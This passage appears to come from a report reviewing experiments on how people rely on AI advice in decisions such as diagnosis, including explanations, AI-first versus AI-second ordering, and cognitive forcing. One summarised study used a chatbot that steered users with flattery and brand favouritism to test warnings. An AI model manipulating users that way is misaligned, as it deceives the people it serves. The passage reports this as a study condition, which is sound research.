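weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

The fraction is how many times more common the finding is when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose 60% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 20% of other lesions. The ratio is 3, so bleeding has a weight of 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3). If 10% of carcinomas itch, compared with 20% of others, itching has a weight of −0.69. If the findings are independent, the weights add up to 0.41, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.5. If one lesion in five is a carcinoma, the two findings together raise the probability of carcinoma from 20% to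 about 27%.

The dermatologist can disagree with part of this calculation without rejecting all of it. Le and colleagues give the example of dense hair in a skin image, which the model may weigh heavily but a clinician knows is irrelevant. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same method to images, in a web application that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

To test the approach, Le and colleagues asked 302 lay people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI misjudged half of the houses. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it, a second saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices without an answer.

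| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Differed from the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Hiding the answer but showing the evidence for it worked badly, apparently because people couldn't tell which price the evidence supported. Showing evidence for every price greatly reduced overreliance. It also increased underreliance, but by less. Participants' probability estimates were also slightly better.

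Any design that weakens an AI's influence has an advantage when the AI is wrong half the time. People who saw evidence for every price rejected 47% of wrong answers and 24% of right ones, compared with 26% and 18% for people who saw a recommendation. If those rates held with a better AI, showing a recommendation would lead to more correct decisions once the AI was more than about 76% accurate. That figure assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong price chose the right one, so the true threshold is probably lower. People might behave differently with a better AI, but a hospital shouldn't assume that hiding a very accurate AI's answers is the cautious choice.

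Hiding the answer also doesn't remove the model's mistakes, because the evidence comes from the same model. One of the houses had a high price, but the model's evidence pointed strongly to "medium", and all the participants chose that.

### Benk and Miller's experiment

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects that accuracy would not reveal. They recruited 320 people online in the UK and analysed data from 290. In each trial, participants saw 16 words, some deliberately misleading, and judged whether a particular theme was present. If they thought it was, they also picked out the words that supported it. Participants completed ten training trials with feedback and ten test trials without.

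The researchers generated the AI's outputs in advance with GPT-4, and 70% of them were right. One group worked without them. A second saw only a yes-or-no recommendation, a third saw the recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and a fourth saw it with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation.

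The groups differed in their decision criterion (c), which is how much evidence people required before saying "yes", but showed no measurable difference in accuracy or sensitivity (d').

| What participants saw | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence and no recommendation | −0.09 (could be chance) |

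All three kinds of recommendation made people more inclined to say the theme was present, and explanations had the largest effect. Tools for exploring alternatives did not undo this shift when a recommendation was also on the screen. Adding an "explore the evidence" panel beside the AI's answer may therefore bring little of the benefit Miller hopes for.

It is less clear whether removing the recommendation prevents the shift. Judging by the published standard errors, the gap between −0.19 and −0.09 could be due to chance. The gap between explanations and evidence alone is large enough to be convincing.

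A lower threshold is not necessarily a fault. Without AI, participants were very reluctant to say "yes", with a *c* of about 1.16. For someone with a d' of 2, moving from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise hits from 44% to 57% and false alarms from 1.5% to 3.4%. That is an improvement if the two errors are equally harmful, but not in Benk and Miller's motivating example, in which a forensic analyst matches suspects to digital files and a false alarm means accusing an innocent person. Evaluators should be concerned that the interface moved the threshold without anyone having decided that it should.

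People who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their threshold further between training and test. Twenty trials are too few to tell whether this drift would continue over months of work.

In Benk and Miller's experiment, support without a recommendation took longest, at an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for a recommendation alone. Le and colleagues found no such difference, but their comparison group also had evidence to read. Much of the extra time in Benk and Miller's experiment may therefore come from having anything to read beyond the answer.

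The participants were lay people working on word puzzles, which are very different from medical decisions. Those who knew more about the task were better at it but had no steadier threshold, and from this Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Knowing more about word puzzles is a weak proxy for years of clinical training, so it is still unclear how professionals' thresholds would move.

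### Why explanations often fail

Explanations meant to help people notice an AI's mistakes can make them more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not those are correct. Le and colleagues list *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) among the studies that found this effect. Explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

Vasconcelos and colleagues replied in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five studies with 731 participants. They thought earlier experiments had used the wrong kinds of task. Some tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, were easy enough that people didn't need the explanation. For harder tasks, the explanation was often as difficult to follow as the task itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a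 Solution?* (2023) describes how they tested this with mazes. An AI proposed an exit, and online workers could accept it or look for the exit themselves.

Some workers got turn-by-turn directions, which took as much effort to check as solving the maze and did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty. Others saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and in the clearest version the line changed from red to blue where it went through a wall. Overreliance fell when the drawing showed that the route crossed a wall, especially in the hardest mazes. In easy mazes, none of the explanations made a difference. In a separate experiment, people overrelied less when a correct answer earned them a bonus.

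Vasconcelos and colleagues see overreliance as partly a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A simple inequality expresses the idea. Checking is worthwhile when:

p × q × B > C

Here *p* is the probability that the AI is wrong, *q* is the probability that checking would reveal and correct the error, *B* is the benefit of avoiding it, and *C* is the time and effort that checking takes. Suppose a clinician would spend up to ten minutes to avoid an error, the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and checking corrects half of its errors. Then checking is worth at most 30 seconds per case. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, checking is worth at most three seconds, which is barely enough time to read a sentence.

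On this account, even perfectly sensible people check less as the AI improves, so explanations have to become quicker to check to keep people checking. The hospital's *B* may also be much larger than the clinician's, since the hospital bears the consequences of a missed cancer and the clinician has 40 more cases to finish. A warning not to overrely on the AI changes none of these quantities, except perhaps people's estimate of *p*.

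The maze experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but errors are harder to verify in many professional decisions than in a maze, where a line through a wall proves that the route is wrong. For example, nothing in a photograph of a skin lesion proves as plainly that a diagnosis is wrong. Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task, and that "maybe we need to build some".

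### Explanations that persuade

Language models can now write a fluent justification for almost any answer, and people can easily read one without checking it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Some participants saw only GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. The rest also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

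Accuracy was about the same in every group. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The extremely persuasive style raised reliance less, perhaps because people distrusted it, so a neutral tone may be riskier.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, found something similar in real work. Their 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 entries to a social innovation competition. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended than those working alone, particularly when it recommended rejection. Both AI groups made better decisions than people working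 alone, but adding rationales to the recommendations did not improve decisions further.

A later paper from the same project, which Wright (2026) quotes at length in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, is more critical of the rationales. It concludes that by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification", they suppressed "productive overrides", in which an evaluator rightly rejects a mistaken recommendation. Evaluators turned down more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The panel's opinion was the only standard of correctness, and experts can also misjudge unconventional ideas. Still, the result is what one would expect if people accept a coherent explanation instead of checking the entry themselves.

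Eye tracking gives more direct evidence of that substitution. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people's gaze shifted towards the explanations and away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They valued the explanations, but accepted no more or less of the AI's advice and felt no more confident. Three participants never noticed the explanations.

Explanations may do some good as well as harm. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, and some of them saw which features had influenced its answer. Finding the AI more transparent was directly linked to fewer switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But people who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both of these beliefs were linked to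 more such switches. The study found no comparable effect on switches from a wrong answer to a right one.

That experiment randomly assigned only the explanations. Participants rated transparency, trust and responsibility themselves, so the evidence for the separate paths is correlational. If the account is right, though, it explains why studies of explanations so often find no overall effect. It also suggests that designers might keep more of the benefit with an explanation that shows the AI's reasoning without promoting its competence, on a screen that makes clear whose decision it is.

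### Explanations in front of clinicians

Professionals may not notice a bad explanation. Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022), in *Painting the black box white*, gave 44 cardiology residents and specialists 20 heart traces, each with a diagnosis and a written explanation. The participants believed that an AI had produced both, but a cardiologist had written the explanations and made 40% of them wrong or not quite relevant. The clinicians rated the faulty explanations only slightly lower than the sound ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also changed their diagnoses more often when they rated the explanations highly. Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for the risk that an otherwise good explanation will mislead people.

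Heatmaps can't contain a false argument, but they convey less information. A heatmap over the right spot shows that this part of the image influenced the AI, but the diagnosis may still be wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested heatmaps with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who looked for fractures and other problems in X-rays of hands and arms. Participants first judged the images without AI help, then saw heatmaps, and finally saw the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage.

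The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong or when students judged images that showed a problem. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, no better than calling them all normal. It had performed well in laboratory tests but did much worse on these hospital images. Every participant saw the heatmap before the diagnosis and judged only three examinations, so the experiment is a poor basis for choosing between a heatmap and a diagnosis. It does suggest that a heatmap doesn't protect users when an AI fails at a new site.

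### A counterexample

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered LSAT questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time. They scored 48.5% when they saw only the AI's predictions, 55.5% with explanations written by experts and 72.5% with explanations from a language model. With the language model's explanations, they accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, so they scored higher than the AI alone.

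The percentages are consistent with about 200 decisions for each kind of support, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too big to dismiss. The task probably explains much of it. A logic question contains everything a person needs to judge an argument about it, so they can spot an explanation that misreads the passage. The facts on the screen don't settle what a stranger earns, however well someone reasons about them, so a written argument about the stranger's income can't be checked in the same way. Clinical work includes both kinds of question. A clinician can easily check a claim that a drug interacts with one the patient already takes, but not a prediction that the patient will probably deteriorate overnight.

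### Chat or a structured screen

Clinicians increasingly get advice from language models through a chat window. Chat could in principle work like Miller's Prudence, since a doctor can name a diagnosis and ask for the evidence against it. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), 12 clinicians worked through complex written cases and rarely used chat this way. They typed in plenty of detail about the case, but then scanned the reply for one point that confirmed their view and moved on. The analysts in Anthropic's trial behaved similarly, and often did not ask their AI agent about alternatives at all.

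When the clinicians had to treat the model as a specialist and write it a formal clinical note, they engaged more with its reasoning. Visual layouts also helped because they let clinicians quickly inspect and compare parts of the AI's reasoning. A chat reply lists diagnoses one after another, so the reader has to remember the first while reading the third. The clinicians disliked nested menus and probabilistic wording, and found voice interaction disruptive.

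These are observations of what 12 people did and said, and the study didn't measure whether a visual layout helps people catch wrong answers. Rahdari and colleagues also cite a randomized trial in which 92 physicians managed cases better with GPT-4 than with conventional resources alone, so chat has some value. But GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it, so there is little sign that the conversation added the physicians' knowledge to the model's.

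A designer can keep the chat window for looking things up and add a separate form for diagnosis. The clinician enters a suspected diagnosis, and the screen lists the findings for and against it in two columns, with two more columns alongside for the main alternative. The clinician then sees contrary evidence without having to think to ask for it.

### Making an answer cheap to check

The maze and LSAT results both suggest using explanations that make a wrong answer easy to spot. If an AI recommends a drug dose, the screen can show the patient's weight and kidney function as the AI read them, next to the relevant line of the guideline. A pharmacist can then spot a misread weight in a second or two. If an AI reports that a benefits claimant earned too much in March, a caseworker can check that quickly from a payslip with the figure marked, but not from a paragraph on why the claimant's income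 pattern suggests ineligibility.

For the skin lesion, the screen could outline the border that the AI treated as irregular and show an earlier photograph at the same scale. The dermatologist could then judge whether the border is irregular and whether the lesion has changed, neither of which a heatmap of the same area would show.

Breaking advice into parts doesn't by itself help people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode wrong advice measurably less often when the AI split its advice into components than when it gave one combined answer. More components may look like more support for the answer, unless some of them can count against it.

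Before adding an explanation, a designer can time a few users on cases with planted errors. If users need 40 seconds to find the error through the explanation and 35 seconds to do the case unaided, they will have little reason to use the explanation. If they find the error in five seconds, the explanation is probably worth the space. The test should also include correct answers, to show whether the explanation leads people to reject those too.

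### Which option suits which task

Showing only the AI's answer suits frequent, quick decisions where the AI is much more accurate than the person and nothing on the screen could make its errors obvious. Sorting routine referrals is a plausible example. This was the fastest option in Benk and Miller's experiment, and written explanations did no better in studies by Marusich and colleagues and by Lane and colleagues. The evaluator should still check whether the answers have made people more inclined to say "yes".

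An answer with reasons is best when a task is hard to do but its result is easy to verify, such as finding a drug interaction in a long record or a contradiction in a case file. The reasons should point to something the person can look at. If an organization needs a fuller written rationale for appeals or audits, it can store one without showing it to the decision-maker.

Showing evidence without an answer can help most when several answers are plausible, the AI is only moderately accurate, and an accountable person has time to think. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) names medicine, law and critical infrastructure as suitable fields. Diagnosing an unusual lesion fits that description, and a decision about a child's safety or an intelligence assessment might too. The experimental support so far comes from lay people pricing houses and solving word puzzles, so a hospital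 considering this design should first compare it with showing only an answer, using its own clinicians and an AI as accurate as the one it will use. In an emergency, or in a screening programme with hundreds of images a day, the extra time of about 20 seconds per decision may make the design impractical even if it improves decisions.

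## Choosing when the AI's answer appears

An interface can show the AI's answer before or after a person judges the case. The German screening viewer does both, showing its "normal" tag before and its safety-net alert after. The advantage of showing the answer afterwards is that people can compare it with their own judgment. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people keep their own judgment when the AI is wrong.

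### AI-first, AI-second and other kinds of cognitive forcing

Suppose a doctor has to classify a recorded heartbeat as normal or abnormal. In an AI-first design, the doctor sees the AI's answer, plays the recording, and then decides. In an AI-second design, the doctor plays the recording, enters an answer, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes their own.

AI-second is one kind of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes the user think before they can accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where it can mean a checklist, a deliberate pause before settling on a diagnosis, or a rule that the doctor must explicitly rule out an alternative. An AI interface can also use:

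- a delay, in which the screen withholds the answer for, say, 30 seconds, in the hope that the user will start on the case in the meantime;
- an answer on request, which appears only if the user clicks a button;
- a partial answer, which leaves the user to work out the rest;
- a required reason, where the user must write why they accept the answer, or respond to a question about it, before going on.

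These steps differ in what they guarantee. AI-second ensures that the user first reaches a judgment, though possibly a careless one. A delay doesn't guarantee even that, because a radiologist can spend 30 seconds reading email. If the answer appears only on request, some people will never ask for it, so they will avoid the AI's errors but also miss its correct answers. A busy clinician can meet a requirement to give a reason by typing "agree", and the requirement can't prevent anchoring because the user has already seen the answer.

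Partial answers have some experimental support. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong and colleagues, 2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. But *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) summarizes partial explanations as better than no explanation and worse than showing the complete solution, which leaves little reason to withhold part of the answer.

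### The meal experiment

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) introduced cognitive forcing to research on AI advice. In its experiment, 199 online workers saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals.

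The experiment had six conditions. In one, workers had no AI. In two, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the other three, which used cognitive forcing, workers either made a first choice before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds while a message claimed the AI was processing the image, or clicked a button to see the suggestion. Each worker used two designs, with 12 scored meals in each, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12.

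The table gives the results for the main choice, which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share of correct choices on meals where the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those meals. On the full decision, which included the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

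Forcing did not improve overall accuracy across the meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, workers chose correctly about 72% of the time if its suggestion appeared at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* also notes that forcing made people rely less on correct advice. Forcing raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right, so the two effects cancel out if the AI is right about 80% of the time. That threshold is very rough, but an AI in clinical use may well be above it, in which case forcing would lower overall accuracy.

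Workers rated the forcing designs less harshly than later accounts suggest. They found the designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but the task no harder, and their slightly lower trust and willingness to use the system could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is a correlation in which workers who did best when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system least. The three forcing designs did not differ measurably in performance or ratings, so the experiment doesn't show which to choose.

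To see who benefited, Buçinca and colleagues also split the workers by "need for cognition", a trait that reflects how much people enjoy mental effort. They concluded that forcing mainly helped those who enjoy it, and later work, such as *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, cites the experiment for this conclusion. The results only partly support it. When the AI was wrong, correct choices of the ingredient to remove rose from 8% to 29% among workers high in need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among the others, nearly the same gain. The groups differed more on the full decision, where accuracy rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second. The workers who enjoyed effort were also the ones who liked forcing less than getting the suggestion at once.

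### The heart-sound trial

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) tested AI-second while the AI was failing. The trial randomly assigned 48 medical staff to an AI-first or an AI-second version of the heartbeat task described above. Each person classified 40 recordings, which came with two visual displays of the sound. All had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation.

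The recordings came in four blocks of ten, half normal and half abnormal. The AI was right on 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone badly wrong.

Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, people with the AI's help scored below the AI's own 90%. From the second block on, they beat the AI but scored below the AI-second group's unaided first answers. The combination therefore did worse than the AI alone for part of the trial and worse than unaided people for the rest.

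The AI-second group did no better overall than the AI-first group (p = 0.716), and in the last block it did worse, with 52% correct compared with 65%. That gap could be due to chance (p of about 0.09, estimated from the published standard deviations), but the difference in how the two groups' scores changed over the four blocks was statistically significant (p = 0.037). The trial gives no sign that AI-second helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

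The accuracy of the AI-second group's first answers did not measurably decline over the four blocks, so the forcing step produced an independent judgment, as its designers intended. People then gave up some of those judgments. In the last block, the AI was wrong every time and there were only two options, so everyone who switched to its answer abandoned a correct one.

Only six of the 48 people (12.5%), three in each group, mentioned the AI's decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said it had become less reliable, with slightly fewer in the AI-second group than in the AI-first group. People's confidence in their own classifications began to drop before their trust in the AI did. People in the AI-second group became less confident even in their first, unaided answers, although those answers were as good as before.

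Schlicker and colleagues call the participants physicians, but 18 of them (37.5%) were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors. Experience made no measurable difference, but with so few experienced doctors, only a large one would have been detectable. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue or boredom may account for some of the decline. The mismatched pictures appeared only in the block where the two groups diverged, so the design can't separate their effect from that of the AI always being wrong. A real fault would also rarely cut a system's accuracy from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a slower drop would probably be even harder to notice.

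### Forcing in other tasks

Cognitive forcing also failed in a study of psychiatric risk decisions. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three designs with 373 participants, who received biased AI recommendations while making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that none of the designs reduced the effect of that bias, particularly among participants low in need for cognition.

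*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-first and AI-second directly, with and without explanations. Its 298 online participants imagined working in a university support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, using grades, exam records and family background. The simulated AI was right about 11 of the 15. Participants in the AI-second groups scored 67% before seeing its advice. After advice, participants across the experiment scored 73%, the same as the AI alone.

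Overreliance was higher with AI-second (p = 0.001), although forcing is meant to reduce it. In the statistical model, the odds of accepting a wrong AI answer were about 1.6 times as high, so if half of AI-first users accepted a given error, about 61% of AI-second users would. The result rests on four wrong answers, the same four for everyone, and the participants had nothing at stake. Spillner and colleagues argue that indifference would more likely have lowered overreliance in the AI-second group, because a bored participant could simply have kept their first answer.

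They also cite an earlier experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often if they had first recorded their own answer. These radiologists' first answers seem to have had some influence on their final ones, though less agreement with the AI is not necessarily better.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging result in writing tasks. They had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing and the draft it produced. Before reviewing the draft, some had to answer short questions about the plan's assumptions, some had to answer "what if" questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and the rest did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental load. Answering both kinds appeared not to help and may have made things worse. Here too, people thought the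 less effective "what if" questions were more helpful.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no such benefit when they required a written response. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes used tactics such as flattery or favouring a brand to steer them. Participants with no protection followed 71.7% of the slanted recommendations. Those who got a warning at the moment of steering followed 53.7%, and those who also had to write a response to the warning followed 63.0%. The 63.0% doesn't differ reliably from either of the other figures, so the writing may have been useless or slightly harmful, but it clearly wasn't a large improvement on the warning alone.

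### AI as a first or second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the effect of the order in which advice is given. Seventy practising US doctors, almost all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for joint diagnosis.

In the AI-first version, clinicians pasted in the case, saw the model's list of diagnoses and next steps, and then wrote their own. In the AI-second version, they first wrote their answers using conventional resources such as search engines and medical references. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the model's analysis, and kept or revised their answers. Both versions could also produce a summary of where the clinician's and model's answers agreed and differed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

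| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI-second | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both versions clearly beat conventional resources. The gap between AI-first and AI-second could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI-second to 7.6 in favour of AI-first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, AI-first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). When clinicians in the AI-second group revised these parts, their score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

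Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't show which order protects clinicians better when that advice is wrong. It shows that seeing the AI's answer early does little harm on average, and may help, when the AI usually outscores the clinician.

The trial also found a problem specific to language models: the model can anchor on the clinician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases, even though the model was instructed to disregard the clinician's answers. A second opinion influenced by the first is much less useful, and the clinician may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. Designers can avoid this by having the model analyse the case and store its answer before it receives anything the clinician has written.

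### What might reconcile the results

Once someone has recorded an answer and the AI contradicts it, they have to decide which of the two is more likely to be right. For a yes/no case, let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's accuracy alone. If their errors are unrelated and each is equally accurate on both kinds of case, then when they disagree:

odds that the AI is right = [a/(1 − a)] × [(1 − h)/h]

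Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly alone and believes the AI's stated accuracy of 96%. The AI's odds of being right are 24 to 1, and the doctor's odds of being wrong are 1 to 4. When they disagree, the odds in the AI's favor are 24 × 0.25 = 6 to 1, so the AI should be right in six out of seven disagreements. Even if cognitive forcing has led the doctor to listen carefully and form an independent judgment, the doctor has good reason to discard it and switch to the AI's answer.

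The next table applies the same assumptions to each block of the trial.

| | AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten cases | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As advertised | 96% | 2.2 | 86% |
| Block 1 | 90% | 2.6 | 69% |
| Block 2 | 60% | 4.4 | 27% |
| Block 3 | 50% | 5.0 | 20% |
| Block 4 | 0% | 8.0 | 0% |

By the second block, doctors should have kept their own answer in nearly three out of four disagreements. To know that, they would have had to notice that disagreements had risen from about two in ten to about four in ten and attribute the increase to the AI. Harder recordings or a decline in the doctors' own performance would have explained the increase equally well. The early drop in confidence suggests that many participants blamed themselves, understandably, since they had just read that the AI was right 96% of the time.

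Confidence probably also depends on how hard the first judgment was. People who find a case easy may commit to an answer and defend it, as discussed earlier for two-step tests, but a minute of struggling with a spectrogram reminds people how unsure they are, and they may then welcome the AI's answer. Spillner and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own results, where people who had already spent time on a first choice seemed more open to the AI's suggestion. The heart-sound participants rated their listening skills at 3 out of 5 on average, and nearly half had no professional experience. But people with relevant expertise can also change a stated view, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did.

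Another difference between the tasks is whether users could see that the AI was wrong. In the meal experiment, the AI's errors came from failing to recognize the main carbohydrate, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognized. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that the rice was missing. A person reviewing a writing plan can similarly compare its assumptions with the original request. In the heart-sound trial, the AI gave a one-word answer without an explanation. When the AI predicts whether a student will drop out or a patient will become violent, users can't confirm the prediction from what is on the screen, because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

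This account fits the pattern quite well, since forcing reduced overreliance only where a closer look would expose the error. In terms of the earlier inequality for when checking is worthwhile, forcing makes people spend the effort *C* but doesn't raise *q*, the probability that checking reveals the error. However, the explanation is after the fact, and the experiments also differ in their participants, number of options and stakes. None of them varied both when the AI's answer appeared and how easy it was to check. An experiment that did so, with the AI's stated accuracy as a third factor, would be more informative than another comparison of AI-first and AI-second on a single task.

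### Time, satisfaction and skill

AI-second takes longer because people judge each case twice. In the dropout experiment, participants took 16.4 minutes with AI-second and 13.8 with AI-first, a difference of about ten seconds per student. Clinicians in the diagnosis trial averaged 688 seconds per case with AI-second and 631 with AI-first. That gap could be due to chance, but it widened to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six people who hadn't followed the instructions.

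An extra minute on a ten-minute diagnosis may be acceptable, but an extra 10 seconds on each of 300 screening images would take 50 minutes of a working day, and an extra 30 seconds would take two and a half hours. A delay is also hard to justify openly. The message in the meal experiment was untrue, since the AI's answer already existed, and clinicians who discovered a similar false message in their own software might reasonably stop believing its other messages.

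Professionals may not mind being asked to think. At least 95% of clinicians in both groups of the diagnosis trial said they enjoyed working with the tool and would use it in their daily job, though they had volunteered for a study of AI and tried the tool for only an hour. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects people in healthcare and law to tolerate more friction than consumers, who usually abandon mentally demanding systems. That tolerance may fade. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. People who are required to give a reason 60 times a day will probably start clicking through the request without thinking.

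The best remaining argument for AI-second may be that it keeps people in practice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that independent assessments could help preserve diagnostic skill, even though they did not improve decisions in the trial. This is plausible because a doctor who always sees the AI's answer first never has to read a case without help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment that also supports this, in which people retained knowledge from AI advice only when they had actively considered it. But learning something new in an experiment is different from keeping a professional skill over years, and none of the trials described here followed people long enough to measure whether they kept their skills.

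If the aim is to keep staff in practice, they don't need to judge every case before seeing the AI's answer. A department could have them do this on a random tenth of cases, which would add about five minutes to the day of a radiologist who reads 300 images, though nobody yet knows whether a tenth is enough to maintain a skill. The department could also use these cases to track how well its staff do without the AI.

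### Fitting the order to the work

AI-first is a reasonable default when the AI is considerably more accurate than its users, decisions are quick and frequent, and something other than the individual user can detect when the system is failing. The diagnosis trial supports AI-first for good language-model advice. The heart-sound trial gives no reason to expect that switching to AI-second would enable users to detect a malfunction reliably.

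Showing the AI's answer second makes more sense when people are about as accurate as the AI and make different mistakes, because their first answers then contain information that the AI lacks. The interface should save those first answers. From the second block of the heart-sound trial on, the first answers were better than the final ones, so a hospital that kept only the final ones would have lost the better answers. When a mistake would be serious enough, the software can send disagreements to a second clinician, who sees both answers without knowing which came from the AI. This resembles the consensus conference in German breast screening, and it doesn't rely on one person to overrule an AI with an impressive reputation. If the doctor is 80% accurate and the AI is 90% accurate, about a quarter of cases would go to the second clinician.

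Designers can also use forcing selectively. Buçinca and colleagues propose using it only in the small share of cases where a model predicts that it would improve the decision, and Spillner and colleagues suggest using AI-second only when the AI's confidence is low. Selective forcing saves time, and users probably take longer to start responding to it out of habit. But it misses errors that the AI makes confidently, and users may learn to assume that a case without a forcing step needs no thought.

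Whatever the order, a forcing step should direct people to something they can check. In the writing experiment, the questions that helped were about the assumptions behind a plan, and adding a second kind of question didn't help. For a drug dose, the screen might ask the pharmacist to enter the patient's weight from the chart before it shows the AI's recommendation, and then flag any difference from the weight the AI used. This exposes one particular error and takes a few seconds, only slightly longer than answering "Are you sure you agree?", which gives the pharmacist nothing specific to check.

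## Showing how reliable the AI is

People often can't check an AI's answer from what is on the screen, but the interface can show how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose an AI marks a mammogram as suspicious. The interface could show the AI's accuracy on all mammograms (say, 90%), its confidence in this mark (65%), or its accuracy on past mammograms from women with similarly dense breasts (70%).

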